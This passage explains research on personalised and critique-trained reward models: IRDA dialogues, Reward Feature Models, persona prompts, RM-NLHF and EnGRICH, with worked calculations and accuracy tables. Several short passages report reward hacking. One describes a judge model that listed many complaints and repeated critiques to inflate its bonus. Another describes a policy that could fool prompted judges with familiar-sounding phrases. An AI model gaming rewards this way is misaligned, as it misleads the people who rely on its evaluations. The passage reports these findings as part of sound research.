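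Suppose p is 0.5 and people accept 90% of correct hypotheses. If they also accept 60% of wrong ones, a "yes" raises the probability that the hypothesis is correct only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. If they accept 20% of wrong ones, it rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. These rates are invented, since neither Blair and colleagues nor Shankar and colleagues planted wrong proposals to measure how often people accept them. The table gives the result for other values of p.

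| Probability before asking | After "yes", if people accept 60% of wrong hypotheses | After "no" | After "yes", if people accept 20% of wrong hypotheses | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The first row may be realistic when there are only a handful of labels. If one correct feature and three accidental ones fit all the labels equally well, each has a 0.25 probability of being the correct one. If an agreeable person then says "yes" to one of them, that feature is still more likely to be wrong than right.

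A "no" from the same agreeable person is much stronger evidence than a "yes". In the middle row, a "no" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, while a "yes" raises it by only 0.10. A system should therefore give more weight to rejections than to acceptances, which it should treat as provisional. One answer provides an average of about 0.09 bits of information if people accept 60% of wrong hypotheses, and 0.40 bits if they accept 20%. An evenly balanced comparison between two trajectories can provide a full bit, so asking about features isn't necessarily more efficient than asking for another label.

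In the calculation, a hypothesis is either right or wrong before the person hears it. If people form preferences during the dialogue, a feature can fail to explain their earlier labels but still predict their later judgments. Researchers therefore have to specify whether a test measures how well the feature explains the earlier labels or how well it predicts later judgments.

### Checking a confirmed feature

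The system can estimate b, the rate at which a person accepts wrong hypotheses, by mixing in decoys. These are proposals that the person's own labels contradict. If someone called an agent respectful when it left its orchard to collect garbage, a decoy might be that they object whenever an agent leaves its orchard. Decoys have to sound as plausible as the model's real mistakes, or people will reject them too easily and the estimate of b will be too low. One person's answers give only a rough estimate, since accepting three decoys out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Pooling the answers of many users would give a usable average. IRDA would also have to delete the decoys from the conversation before using it as a prompt, and tell the person about them in case one has planted an idea.

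Asking for a counterexample makes people less likely to agree without thinking. After someone accepts "respectful agents stay in their own orchard", the system could ask when an agent could leave and still be respectful. The answer "when it comes to pick up my garbage" would reveal an exception that a "yes" would have hidden. If the person can't think of one, the system can search its pool for a trajectory that breaks the rule and ask them to judge it. A judgment on a concrete case is better evidence than a defence of the rule, because people easily defend choices they never made. It also exposes differences in meaning, like the two readings of the hashtag rule.

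The most direct test is to check whether each confirmed feature predicts labels that the model has not seen. Before the dialogue begins, the person could label ten extra trajectories without explaining them, which would take less than three minutes at the orchard participants' pace. The system would keep these labels out of the prompt. Suppose a correct feature matches a label 90% of the time and an irrelevant one matches half the time. Four matches on four labels would then raise the probability that the feature is correct from the agreeable person's 0.60 to 0.94, while three matches and one miss would raise it only to 0.64. The test can't distinguish features that always occur together, so it doesn't replace the counterexample.

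Labels collected before the dialogue also help distinguish old preferences from new ones. If the person labels another ten trajectories afterwards, a feature that predicts both sets of labels was probably part of their standard all along, while one that predicts only the later set became part of it during the dialogue, through reflection or suggestion. The system can then show the person a case from the first set whose label the new feature would reverse and ask which judgment they stand by, preferably a few days later and without mentioning the feature.

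## How the results compare with conventional reward models

A dialogue about features takes time that a person could spend labelling more cases, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting reward model predicts the person's judgments better than a model fitted to labels alone. Blair and colleagues tested whether it does in their two studies of IRDA. They used GPT-3.5 to score behaviour and, according to their 2024 account, GPT-4 Turbo to propose the features.

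### How the two studies worked

The 21 participants in the orchard study were from the University of Waterloo and aged 18 to 39. Four agents each owned a quarter of the 6×6 grid. Participants watched the blue agent, which earned a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. Two of its neighbours stood still and the third moved around.

In the self-driving study, nine people from the same university decided what a car with failed brakes should do in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an earlier project on ethical choices by self-driving cars. In one dilemma, the car can either drive on and hit four girls and a female doctor crossing against a red signal, or swerve and hit four boys and a male doctor crossing on a green one.

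Of the 50 labels that each participant gave after the dialogue, Blair and colleagues used 30 to train neural networks and the other 20 to test all the methods:

- **IRDA** scored cases from a prompt with the whole dialogue, including the person's explanations of four trajectories or six dilemmas.
- **The prompt without dialogue**, modelled on Kwon and colleagues' method, held the person's explained examples but no discussion of features.
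- **A personal network** learned from one person's 30 labels.
- **A pooled network** learned from everyone's labels, 630 in the orchard study and 270 in the self-driving study.

The networks count as conventional reward models, but they have only a single layer of 32 hidden units and start with no knowledge of the task. In the self-driving study, Blair and colleagues also trained larger networks on pictures of the dilemmas.

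In the orchard study, one label was much more common than the other, so the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the cases the person called respectful and its accuracy on the cases they called disrespectful. If someone calls 15 of 20 trajectories respectful, a model that always answers "respectful" has an accuracy of 75% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

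### The results

| Method | Orchard (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Prompt without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Personal network | 59% | 79% |
| Pooled network | 48% | 77% |
| Personal network, pictures | – | 67% |
| Pooled network, pictures | – | 77% |

In the orchard study, IRDA beat the prompt without dialogue by 9 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 13, p = .002). It beat the personal networks by the same margin, although they had 30 labels per person and IRDA had only four explained trajectories.

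In the self-driving study, IRDA's advantage over the prompt without dialogue was 12 points, but the evidence is weaker. With only nine participants, the confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points and p is .05. The interval extends much further above 12 points than below it, which suggests that a few participants account for much of the gain. Blair and colleagues called this difference significant in 2024 but no longer described it that way in 2025.

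The personal networks scored 79% on the dilemmas (confidence interval 74% to 84%), far better than IRDA. This contradicts a figure caption in the 2024 account, which says that IRDA consistently outperformed the other approaches in this study.

Even IRDA's better result, a balanced accuracy of 68%, means that the reward model misjudges about a third of the cases, averaged over the two labels. Blair and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the studies don't show how much damage such errors would do.

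### Why the ranking reversed

The networks' input differed greatly between the studies. For the orchard, each network received the full grid encoding, which is 3,240 numbers for a 30-step trajectory. With 32 hidden units, the first layer alone has more than 100,000 weights, which a personal network had to learn from 30 labels. None of the 3,240 numbers directly represents trespassing or theft, so the network would have to learn to recognize both from positions.

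For the dilemmas, the small networks received 26 numbers, so their first layer had only 832 weights. Each number gave the difference between the two outcomes in one respect, such as how many people the car would hit, whether they had a green signal, or how many girls were among them. Eight of the nine participants said they considered the number of casualties, and eight said they considered traffic rules. So the designers of the 26 numbers had already identified the features that a dialogue is supposed to uncover, and the network only had to learn how much each one mattered.

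The networks trained on pictures support this explanation. Without the ready-made features, a personal network's accuracy fell from 79% to 67%, about the same as IRDA's 65%. The natural next step would be to turn the features that people confirm into numbers and train a small network on them. In the orchard, the inputs could be the time an agent spends in other orchards and the number of apples it takes there. Blair and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two approaches, in which the verbal reward model labels extra cases for a conventional one.

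Blair and colleagues also point to agreement among participants, which was higher in the self-driving study (Fleiss' kappa of 0.460) than in the orchard study (0.336). Participants' features also overlapped more in the self-driving study, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.464, compared with 0.357 in the orchard study. Jaccard similarity is the number of features two people share divided by the total number of different features they use between them. If one person uses three features, another uses four and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4.

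Agreement between people explains why pooling their labels worked for the dilemmas, but not why IRDA did worse, since the small personal networks did at least as well as the pooled ones without using other people's labels. With pictures, pooling raised accuracy from 67% to 77%, so it seems to help most when the input is hard to learn from and people largely agree.

### What pooling loses

The pooled network scored 48% in the orchard study, no better than guessing. Blair and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people's ideas of respect differ, because 21 times as many labels did not help. Disagreement probably explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it.

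If both labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.336 would mean that two participants gave the same label in 0.5 + 0.336 × 0.5 = 67% of cases. A model that always gave the majority's label would then match between 67% and 79% of all labels, depending on how the disagreement was spread across cases. The orchard labels were lopsided, so these figures are rough, but such a model should still have done much better than 48%. For the dilemmas, the same calculation gives 73% to 84%, and both pooled networks scored within that range.

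The pooled network's training data may be the other reason. All participants labelled the same cases, so if the researchers used the same 30 for everyone, the 630 labels covered only 30 different trajectories. Twenty-one labels for one trajectory show how many participants agreed on a verdict, but not which of the 3,240 numbers led to it.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also found large differences between individual users' preferences and the average. It ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Both methods rank models from users' choices, so the large gap suggests that the lower figure partly reflects unstable estimates from few votes per person. Even a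 correlation of 0.43 is low enough that a personal reward model could fit a user's preferences much better than a shared one.

### Minutes instead of examples

Blair and colleagues describe IRDA as more sample-efficient than supervised learning, using four examples rather than 30. But each IRDA example includes an explanation and a discussion, so it takes longer to provide than a label.

| | Orchard | Self-driving car |
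|---|---|---|
| Average length of the dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |
| Average time for 50 labels | 13 min 37 s | 11 min 51 s |
| Time for 30 labels at that pace | 8 min 10 s | 7 min 7 s |
| Labels that fit into the dialogue's time | 58 | 77 |

For the dilemmas, 30 plain labels gave a more accurate reward model in less than half the time. In the orchard study, the dialogue took about twice as long as the 30 labels, and its reward model scored 9 points higher. The fair comparison would be with a personal network trained on 58 labels, which nobody measured.

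These times probably understate somewhat how long labelling takes, because participants labelled the cases after a long dialogue about the same task, when they had already thought about what mattered to them. Someone who started with the labels might be slower and less consistent. Times also varied widely between people, with orchard dialogues lasting from 7 to 31 minutes.

### What else could explain the gain from dialogue

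The order of the sessions puts the prompt without dialogue at a disadvantage, because it contained only what participants had said before they saw the system's proposals, while the test labels came afterwards. If a participant began to care about garbage during the dialogue, this prompt would get cases wrong even if it had captured their original standard accurately. The networks did not have this problem, because their training labels came from the same session as the test labels. The timing can inflate IRDA's lead over the other prompt, but not its lead over the networks.

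The prompt without dialogue also contained less text and may have contained one fewer example. IRDA's gain could come from the proposed features, from the person's reflection, or from more of the person's words. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a second group the same 16 minutes to explain more trajectories, without the system proposing any features. Someone who explains eight trajectories may mention most of the features that a language model would have suggested.

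In the self-driving study, IRDA did better than the other prompt, although almost none of the nine participants revised their explanations. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when it doesn't change them, but the sample is too small to establish this.

### Learning a new person's weights from shared features

A network trained from scratch for each person is a weak conventional reward model. A stronger one first learns from many people what preferences tend to depend on, then learns only a few numbers about each new person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call their version the Reward Feature Model. Its reward is again a weighted sum of features, with the same features for everyone but different weights for each person. Nobody names the features. A language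 model with d outputs learns them from ordinary comparisons, each labelled with the person who made it. For a new person, the system freezes the features and fits only the d weights, by logistic regression on that person's comparisons.

Suppose one feature happens to track length and another formality, and answer A scores 2 points higher than B on length and 1 point lower on formality. For someone with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the difference in reward is 0.8, so they would choose A with a probability of 69%. For someone with weights of −0.5 and 0.2 on the same features, the difference is −1.2 and the probability is 23%.

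Barreto and colleagues used simulated users so they could control how much the users disagreed. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The two-billion-parameter model learned 32 features from about 61,000 pairs of answers and the choices of 60 simulated users. They then adapted it to 500 new users.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy on new pairs |
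|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| None (ordinary reward model for everyone) | 62.6% |

The Reward Feature Model did worse than an ordinary reward model that made no distinction between users when it was adapted with five comparisons or fewer. It did clearly better with ten, and most of the improvement came by 30, although the figure for 30 has a margin of error of about eight points. The model is therefore weakest with the four to six examples that IRDA uses.

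The shared features have to be learned from data that distinguishes between raters. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to ten comparisons from each new user gave an accuracy of 62.9%, practically the same as without any adaptation.

This raises the question of whether to collect many labels from a few people or a few labels from many. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. For m raters with n labels each, and leaving out constants and a term that matters only when m is small, the gap grows with

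√((W/n + B) / m)

W is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. Increasing the number of labels per person, n, shrinks only W/n, so with a fixed group of raters some error always remains. Suppose W is 0.1, B is 0.05 and the budget is 1,000 labels. Fifty people with 20 labels each give a value of 0.033, while 1,000 people with one label each give 0.012. Using many raters therefore gives a better bound, but the formula doesn't include the extra cost of recruiting and instructing 1,000 people.

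Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's comparisons in a prompt, and both models did no better than chance. But the prompt was a poor test of a verbal reward model. The researchers told the models to judge impartially and as objectively as possible, and presented the user's choices as examples "to help you understand the task". They didn't ask the models to predict what that user would choose. The simulated users also didn't explain their choices, and they chose answers by counting adverbs, which few real people do.

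A more realistic test used existing reward models, trained on real people's preferences, to simulate users. After 50 comparisons, the Reward Feature Model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The simulated users reflect the averaged preferences of groups, so it remains uncertain how well the method works for individuals.

### Tests with real users and newer models

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues tested prompts against trained personal reward models on the choices of real chatbot users. Their method needs no dialogue. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, and the system keeps the reasoning that best predicts the user's other choices. The model then turns this reasoning into a short description of the user, called a persona, and the system adds the user's most informative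 earlier choices to the prompt as examples.

The test used 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. With a language model of 70 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
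| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Trained personal model (Group Preference Optimization) | 58.1% | 55.7% |

The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and one for PRISM, so prompts with examples were at least as good as this trained model. Other trained models did about as well as the best prompts, even with a language model of three billion parameters. One reached 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and another reached 58.3% on PRISM. Combining the personal prompts with a trained reward model gave the best results overall.

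All these figures are low, partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language models disagreed strongly. The persona alone did not help the largest model, which is more telling. A persona is a set of candidate features that the user had no chance to confirm, and it was less useful than the choices it came from. This fits the concern that a plausible explanation of a few labels is often wrong, but the experiment can't show whether user confirmation would have fixed the problem.

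A test of personal writing style showed a clearer disadvantage for prompting. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a system had to pick the best of 30 candidate texts for a user. Qwen3-4B, a small language model with a description of the user in its prompt, compared the candidates in pairs and chose correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A reward model trained for individual users improved the selected texts by 15.5% over a random choice, compared with 1.3% for the prompted model. However, the researchers counted a text as better if it shared more words with a reference text, which is a narrow measure of what a person likes.

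In the same test, the prompted model took 1.63 seconds per selection, because it needed 29 calls, while the trained model took 0.05 seconds. At those speeds, a million selections would take the prompted model about 19 days and the trained model about 14 hours.

Larger and newer models don't necessarily predict human ratings better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when prompted for the same task. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so part of the error may come from asking them instead of the user each answer was written for.

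*APM* (2026) describes a weakness of prompted judges. The researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A language model acting as judge still gave these answers higher scores for personalisation. Putting a user profile in the judge's prompt reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A policy trained with such a judge could exploit this by adding familiar-sounding phrases.

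*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, but it is less informative about personal reward models than it first appears. Gemini 3 Flash wrote its 2,830 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair following a user's own criteria and the other avoiding them. The same model also achieved the highest accuracy, between 72% and 76% depending on the topic. The best conventional model reached 75% on one topic, and the best personal model 68%.

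In this main comparison, however, the researchers withheld the users' histories, because ordinary reward models can't make good use of them. The scores therefore mostly show how well a model can choose between answers using general judgment alone. General judgment worked quite well, probably because the answers that ignored the user's criteria were also somewhat less helpful in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. The personal models also had only one question per user, so their low scores are weak evidence against them.

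### Choosing between the methods

The orchard study remains the best evidence for dialogue. It concerns a value that people interpret differently, in a setting where nobody had listed the relevant features, and a 16-minute conversation worked better than 30 labels. If good numerical features already exist, as they did for the dilemmas, labels are the better use of a person's time.

For a service with many users, the Reward Feature Model looks more attractive, since each new user needs to make only 10 to 30 comparisons. But someone must first collect tens of thousands of comparisons from other people, and the features have to cover what the new user cares about. They could miss a preference that none of the earlier raters had, which a user could simply state in a dialogue. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on judging websites, describes a similar choice between a prompted model, which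 needs no training data, and a trained reward model, which can be more accurate and cheaper to run once there is enough data from the same domain.

The accuracies below come from different tasks, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

| Method | Data needed | Person's time | Cost per judgment | What a person can inspect | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4–6 explained examples and a discussion of features | 16–18 minutes | One language-model call | The whole conversation | Orchard 68%, car 65% |
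| Prompt with explained examples | Up to 4–6 explained examples | Part of the dialogue's time | One language-model call | Examples and explanations | Orchard 59%, car 53% |
| Prompt with earlier choices (Ryan and colleagues) | Often 5–15 comparisons | Not measured | One language-model call | Persona and examples | Chatbot Arena 62%, PRISM 57–58% |
| Small personal network | 30 labels | 7–8 minutes | Almost nothing | Little beyond the verdict | Orchard 59%, car 79% |
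| Small pooled network | 30 labels from each of 21 or 9 people | 7–8 minutes each | Almost nothing | Little beyond the verdict | Orchard 48%, car 77% |
| Reward Feature Model | 10–30 comparisons, plus about 61,000 from other raters | Not measured | One pass through a two-billion-parameter model | Weights of unnamed features | Simulated users 71–77% |

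## Training reward models on critiques

IRDA puts a person's comments in a language model's prompt without changing the model. Developers can also train a reward model on critiques, which are statements of what is good or bad about a behaviour. The reward model can then learn from many people's comments, and some methods need no one to supply critiques after training. A critique can be used in training as extra text, an implied comparison, marks on parts of an answer, or a target for the reward model's own critique.

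### Critiques as extra text

The smallest change keeps the conventional reward model and gives it more to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started from 5,000 human comparisons and had a language model write a short critique of every answer. These critiques are "synthetic" because no person wrote them. The language model saw one answer at a time, without the person's choice. Ye and colleagues then attached each critique to its answer and fitted the reward model to the human choices:

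loss = −log σ(r(A with its critique) − r(B with its critique) − m)

The margin m is larger when the annotator rated one answer much better than the other. The reward model still outputs a single number, and the same language model has to critique every new answer before the reward model can score it.

Ye and colleagues tried six critics and three starting models. Some of their results on 1,431 coding and reasoning questions from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were:

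| Critiques written by | LLaMA2-7B | Command 35B (base model) | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the two base models a lot, but the weakest critic's critiques made LLaMA2-7B perform worse than it did without any. On these questions, every critic lowered the accuracy of Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques reduced Command R's accuracy from 63.4% to 51.3%. Critiques therefore seem to provide knowledge that a reward model could also get from more labels.

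Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. They base this on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. Training on 5,000 pairs with these critiques gave better results than training on 200,000 pairs without any. With Command R+'s critiques, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 ordinary pairs, or 18 each. The advantage of Command R+'s critiques shrank as the data grew, and had nearly disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

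The critiques might simply pass on a stronger model's verdict. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to rate the answers directly from 0 to 10. It rated the better answer higher in only 7% of the reasoning pairs, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. The reward models that read its critiques did far better. But the test gave no credit for ties, and a result so far below 50% suggests that most pairs tied, so the scores may understate how well Command R+ could tell the answers apart.

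In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on its own critiques instead of a stronger critic's. Their method, Critic-RM, keeps only the good critiques, then trains the model to write critiques and predict rewards at the same time. They report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted language models. These gains can't come from a stronger critic's knowledge, so writing out the reasons may help by itself, although the filtering probably contributes too.

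### Implied comparisons and marked passages

Yang and colleagues' method ranks the path that a remark implies above both the path shown and those that other remarks would have produced. A small invented example shows what this does to the reward. Suppose the remark is "move farther from the stove" and the reward is w₁ × distance from the stove + w₂ × speed. The remark implies a path one unit farther away, while "move faster" would have implied a path one unit faster. The loss is then

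−log σ(w₁) − log σ(w₁ − w₂)

If both weights start at zero, the first update raises w₁ and lowers w₂, the weight of speed, by half as much, even though the person never mentioned speed. The remark also indicates that the robot should keep more distance, but not how much. A reward that always rises with distance would eventually favour a path that can't reach the spoon, so the robot needs further remarks to learn when it is far enough away.

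*Text2Grad*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, identifies which parts of an answer a comment applies to. Suppose a doctor reads the answer that recommended 400 mEq of sodium bicarbonate and writes, "The formula is right, but the dose is far too high." A language model links each part of the comment to the words it refers to. The words of the formula could receive +1, those of the dose −1 and all others 0. A reward model learns to predict these scores for new answers and to write an explanation alongside them. A single bad score for the whole answer would also make the correct formula less likely.

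Marks work for errors in an answer's text but not for omissions. If an answer never warns against correcting the acidity too fast, there are no words to mark, and penalizing a nearby sentence would teach the model to avoid text that wasn't the problem.

### Right choices with wrong reasons

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write a critique before giving a preference or score. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. In the typical setup, the model reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and chooses an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human label and 0 otherwise, whatever the critique contains.

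*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human critic preferred the first answer because the second was historically inaccurate, for instance in mainly blaming Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model also chose the first answer, which would have earned it the full reward, but it called both answers factually correct and praised the first one's structure.

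Wang and colleagues measured how common this is using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare answers and write down their reasons. Another language model judged whether each generated critique agreed with the human one. When the evaluated models chose correctly, their critiques were inadequate in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a seven-billion-parameter generative reward model. In mathematics, a correct result almost never came with invalid reasoning.

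The difference comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose a model finds the decisive reason in 60% of pairs and guesses in the other 40%. Half of the guesses are right, so it chooses correctly in 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those correct choices are lucky guesses. With ten possible answers instead of two, lucky guesses would make up only 4% of all cases, or about 6% of the correct ones. A mathematical problem usually has far more than ten possible answers.

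With two answers, lucky guesses are as frequent as unlucky ones. If a model's accuracy is a, the share of its correct choices that are lucky is therefore (1 − a)/a. This can be compared with the measured rates:

| Model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Lucky share if it guesses | Measured share with inadequate critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 34% |
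| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 54% | 44% |

Guessing alone would produce about the same rates. Claude's excess may come from surface cues, such as tidy structure, that predict people's choices better than chance, or from good reasons that the human critic did not give.

When a reward model writes a flawed critique but makes the correct choice by luck, training makes that critique more likely too, because the advantage applies to every word of the output. The model can then drift towards praise that fits almost any answer.

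### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for the critique:

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format
- R = 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- R = 1 + λs if it chooses the right one

Here s is 1 if the critique agrees with the human one and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model judges the same pair four times, choosing correctly each time, but only two of its critiques agree with the human critique. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Wang and colleagues also divide the advantages by the standard deviation. Without the bonus, all four rewards would be 1 and all four advantages 0, so the model would learn nothing from this pair.

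To set s, GPT-5 mini lists the core arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice alone, and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match a human argument, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critique earns the bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. If the person named a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, the critique is compared with that error alone. A critique that names the error and one other core argument has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With two other arguments, F1 is exactly 0.5 and the critique gets no bonus, even if both arguments are true. The score therefore favours critiques that focus on the fatal error.

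Wang and colleagues first used recall alone, and the model learned to list many complaints so that some would match. They switched to F1, but the model later began to repeat the same critique many times, and its choices got worse while the bonus rose. They now instruct the judge to give a score of zero to any critique that repeats itself.

After training, the critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in critiques from a model that learned from choices alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

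### Extending critiques to data that has none

Most preference datasets contain choices without critiques. Wang and colleagues had 36,255 comparisons with human critiques and 127,807 without. When they split HelpSteer3 in half and gave the bonus only to the half with human critiques, the results were worse than with no bonus. They attribute this to conflicting rewards.

They therefore trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It is a copy of the generative reward model with a final layer that outputs a number, M. It reads the question, both answers and the generated critique, but never a human critique. On the data with human critiques, it learns to make the squared difference between M and the actual R small. On the rest, a correct choice earns

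R = 1 + max(0, M − 1)

For a correct choice, a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1. A wrong choice gets 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

MetaRM's predictions go out of date as training changes the critiques. At each step, Wang and colleagues therefore update it on new critiques that have a human counterpart, then use it to score the rest. In the test with half of HelpSteer3 in each group, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 53.5% without MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated one. With a second starting model, the figures were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%. Most of the gain came from adding MetaRM, and updating it added less than one percentage point.

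### Checking a critique point by point

MetaRM compresses a critique into one number, which can't show what the critique missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the individual points. The large language model Qwen3.7-Max turned 12,000 human critiques into lists of key points. A smaller model, the list writer, learned to produce such a list from only the question and the two answers. Another, the checker, learned to label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.

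Let m, u and e be the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Precision is m/(m + e) and recall is m/(m + u + e), which gives

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critique covers three of a list's five points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong. With m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, F1 is 6/9 = 0.67. Deleting the false statement would raise F1 to 0.75, adding the missing point would raise it to 0.80, and correcting the false statement would raise it to 0.89. The reward for a correct choice is 1 + λF1. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives a reward of 1.33 for the original critique. Unlike RM-NLHF's all-or-nothing bonus, this one also distinguishes a fair critique from an excellent one.

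However, the formula counts only errors about points on the list, so a critique can add a false claim about something else without penalty. In RM-NLHF, by contrast, an unmatched core argument lowers precision.

The labels also help when all eight of the model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong answer, so that every reward and advantage is 0. The system then picks one attempt at random and shows the model that attempt's critique with the labelled key points, without revealing which answer is right. If the revised attempt chooses correctly, it replaces the original. With an F1 of 0.67, the revised attempt has an advantage of +1.17, and the other seven each have −0.17. Training then treats the revised critique as if the model had written it without help.

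For the 48,000 comparisons without human critiques, the list writer still learns from the choices. It is rewarded more when its key points give higher F1 scores to critiques that led to the right choice than to critiques that led to the wrong one. This brings back some of the original problem, because a list could separate the two groups without containing a person's real reasons. On the data with human critiques, the list writer is also trained to reproduce the ranking that the human key points give, which should limit how far its lists drift from people's real reasons.

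### How much accuracy improved

Both papers measured how often the reward model chose the answer that people or an objective check had marked as better. The fairest comparison is with the same starting model trained on choices alone. Each cell below gives the accuracy after training on choices alone, followed by the accuracy with critiques.

| Benchmark | RM-NLHF, Qwen 7B | EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | EnGRICH, Gemma3-12B |
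|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3 → 73.8 | 75.2 → 77.1 | 75.8 → 77.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 → 57.6 | 62.3 → 65.4 | 55.6 → 59.9 |
| RM-Bench | – | 73.8 → 75.1 | 72.6 → 74.7 |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.1 → 68.2 | 74.6 → 77.5 | 75.2 → 78.3 |
| HREF | 66.5 → 69.3 | 56.2 → 62.6 | 64.3 → 66.9 |
| LitBench (creative writing) | 65.4 → 65.8 | 63.3 → 65.7 | 66.7 → 69.6 |
| WQ-Arena (writing) | 53.1 → 54.2 | 56.1 → 61.2 | 61.9 → 65.2 |
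| WPB (writing) | 53.3 → 55.2 | – | – |
| **Average** | **61.6 → 63.4** | **65.9 → 69.2** | **67.4 → 70.3** |
| **Gain in points** | **1.9** | **3.3** | **2.9** |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, which would make the gain 3.2 points. But that average leaves out WPB, one of the two hardest benchmarks for their model, while the average for choices alone includes it. The same error exaggerates the benefit of withholding the bonus after a wrong choice. Over all seven benchmarks, dropping that rule lowers the average only from 63.4% to 62.8%.

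The gains are modest but appear on every benchmark. The human critiques all came from HelpSteer3, so what the models learned carried over to other kinds of questions. Both papers give one score per benchmark without a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

Li and colleagues also trained their two starting models with RM-NLHF. Compared with training on choices alone, it scored 0.32 points higher with Qwen3-4B and 0.23 points lower with Gemma3-12B. They used 60,000 comparisons instead of 164,000 and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Even so, RM-NLHF's gain was not replicated in the one comparison by another group, and no other group has yet run such a comparison for EnGRICH.

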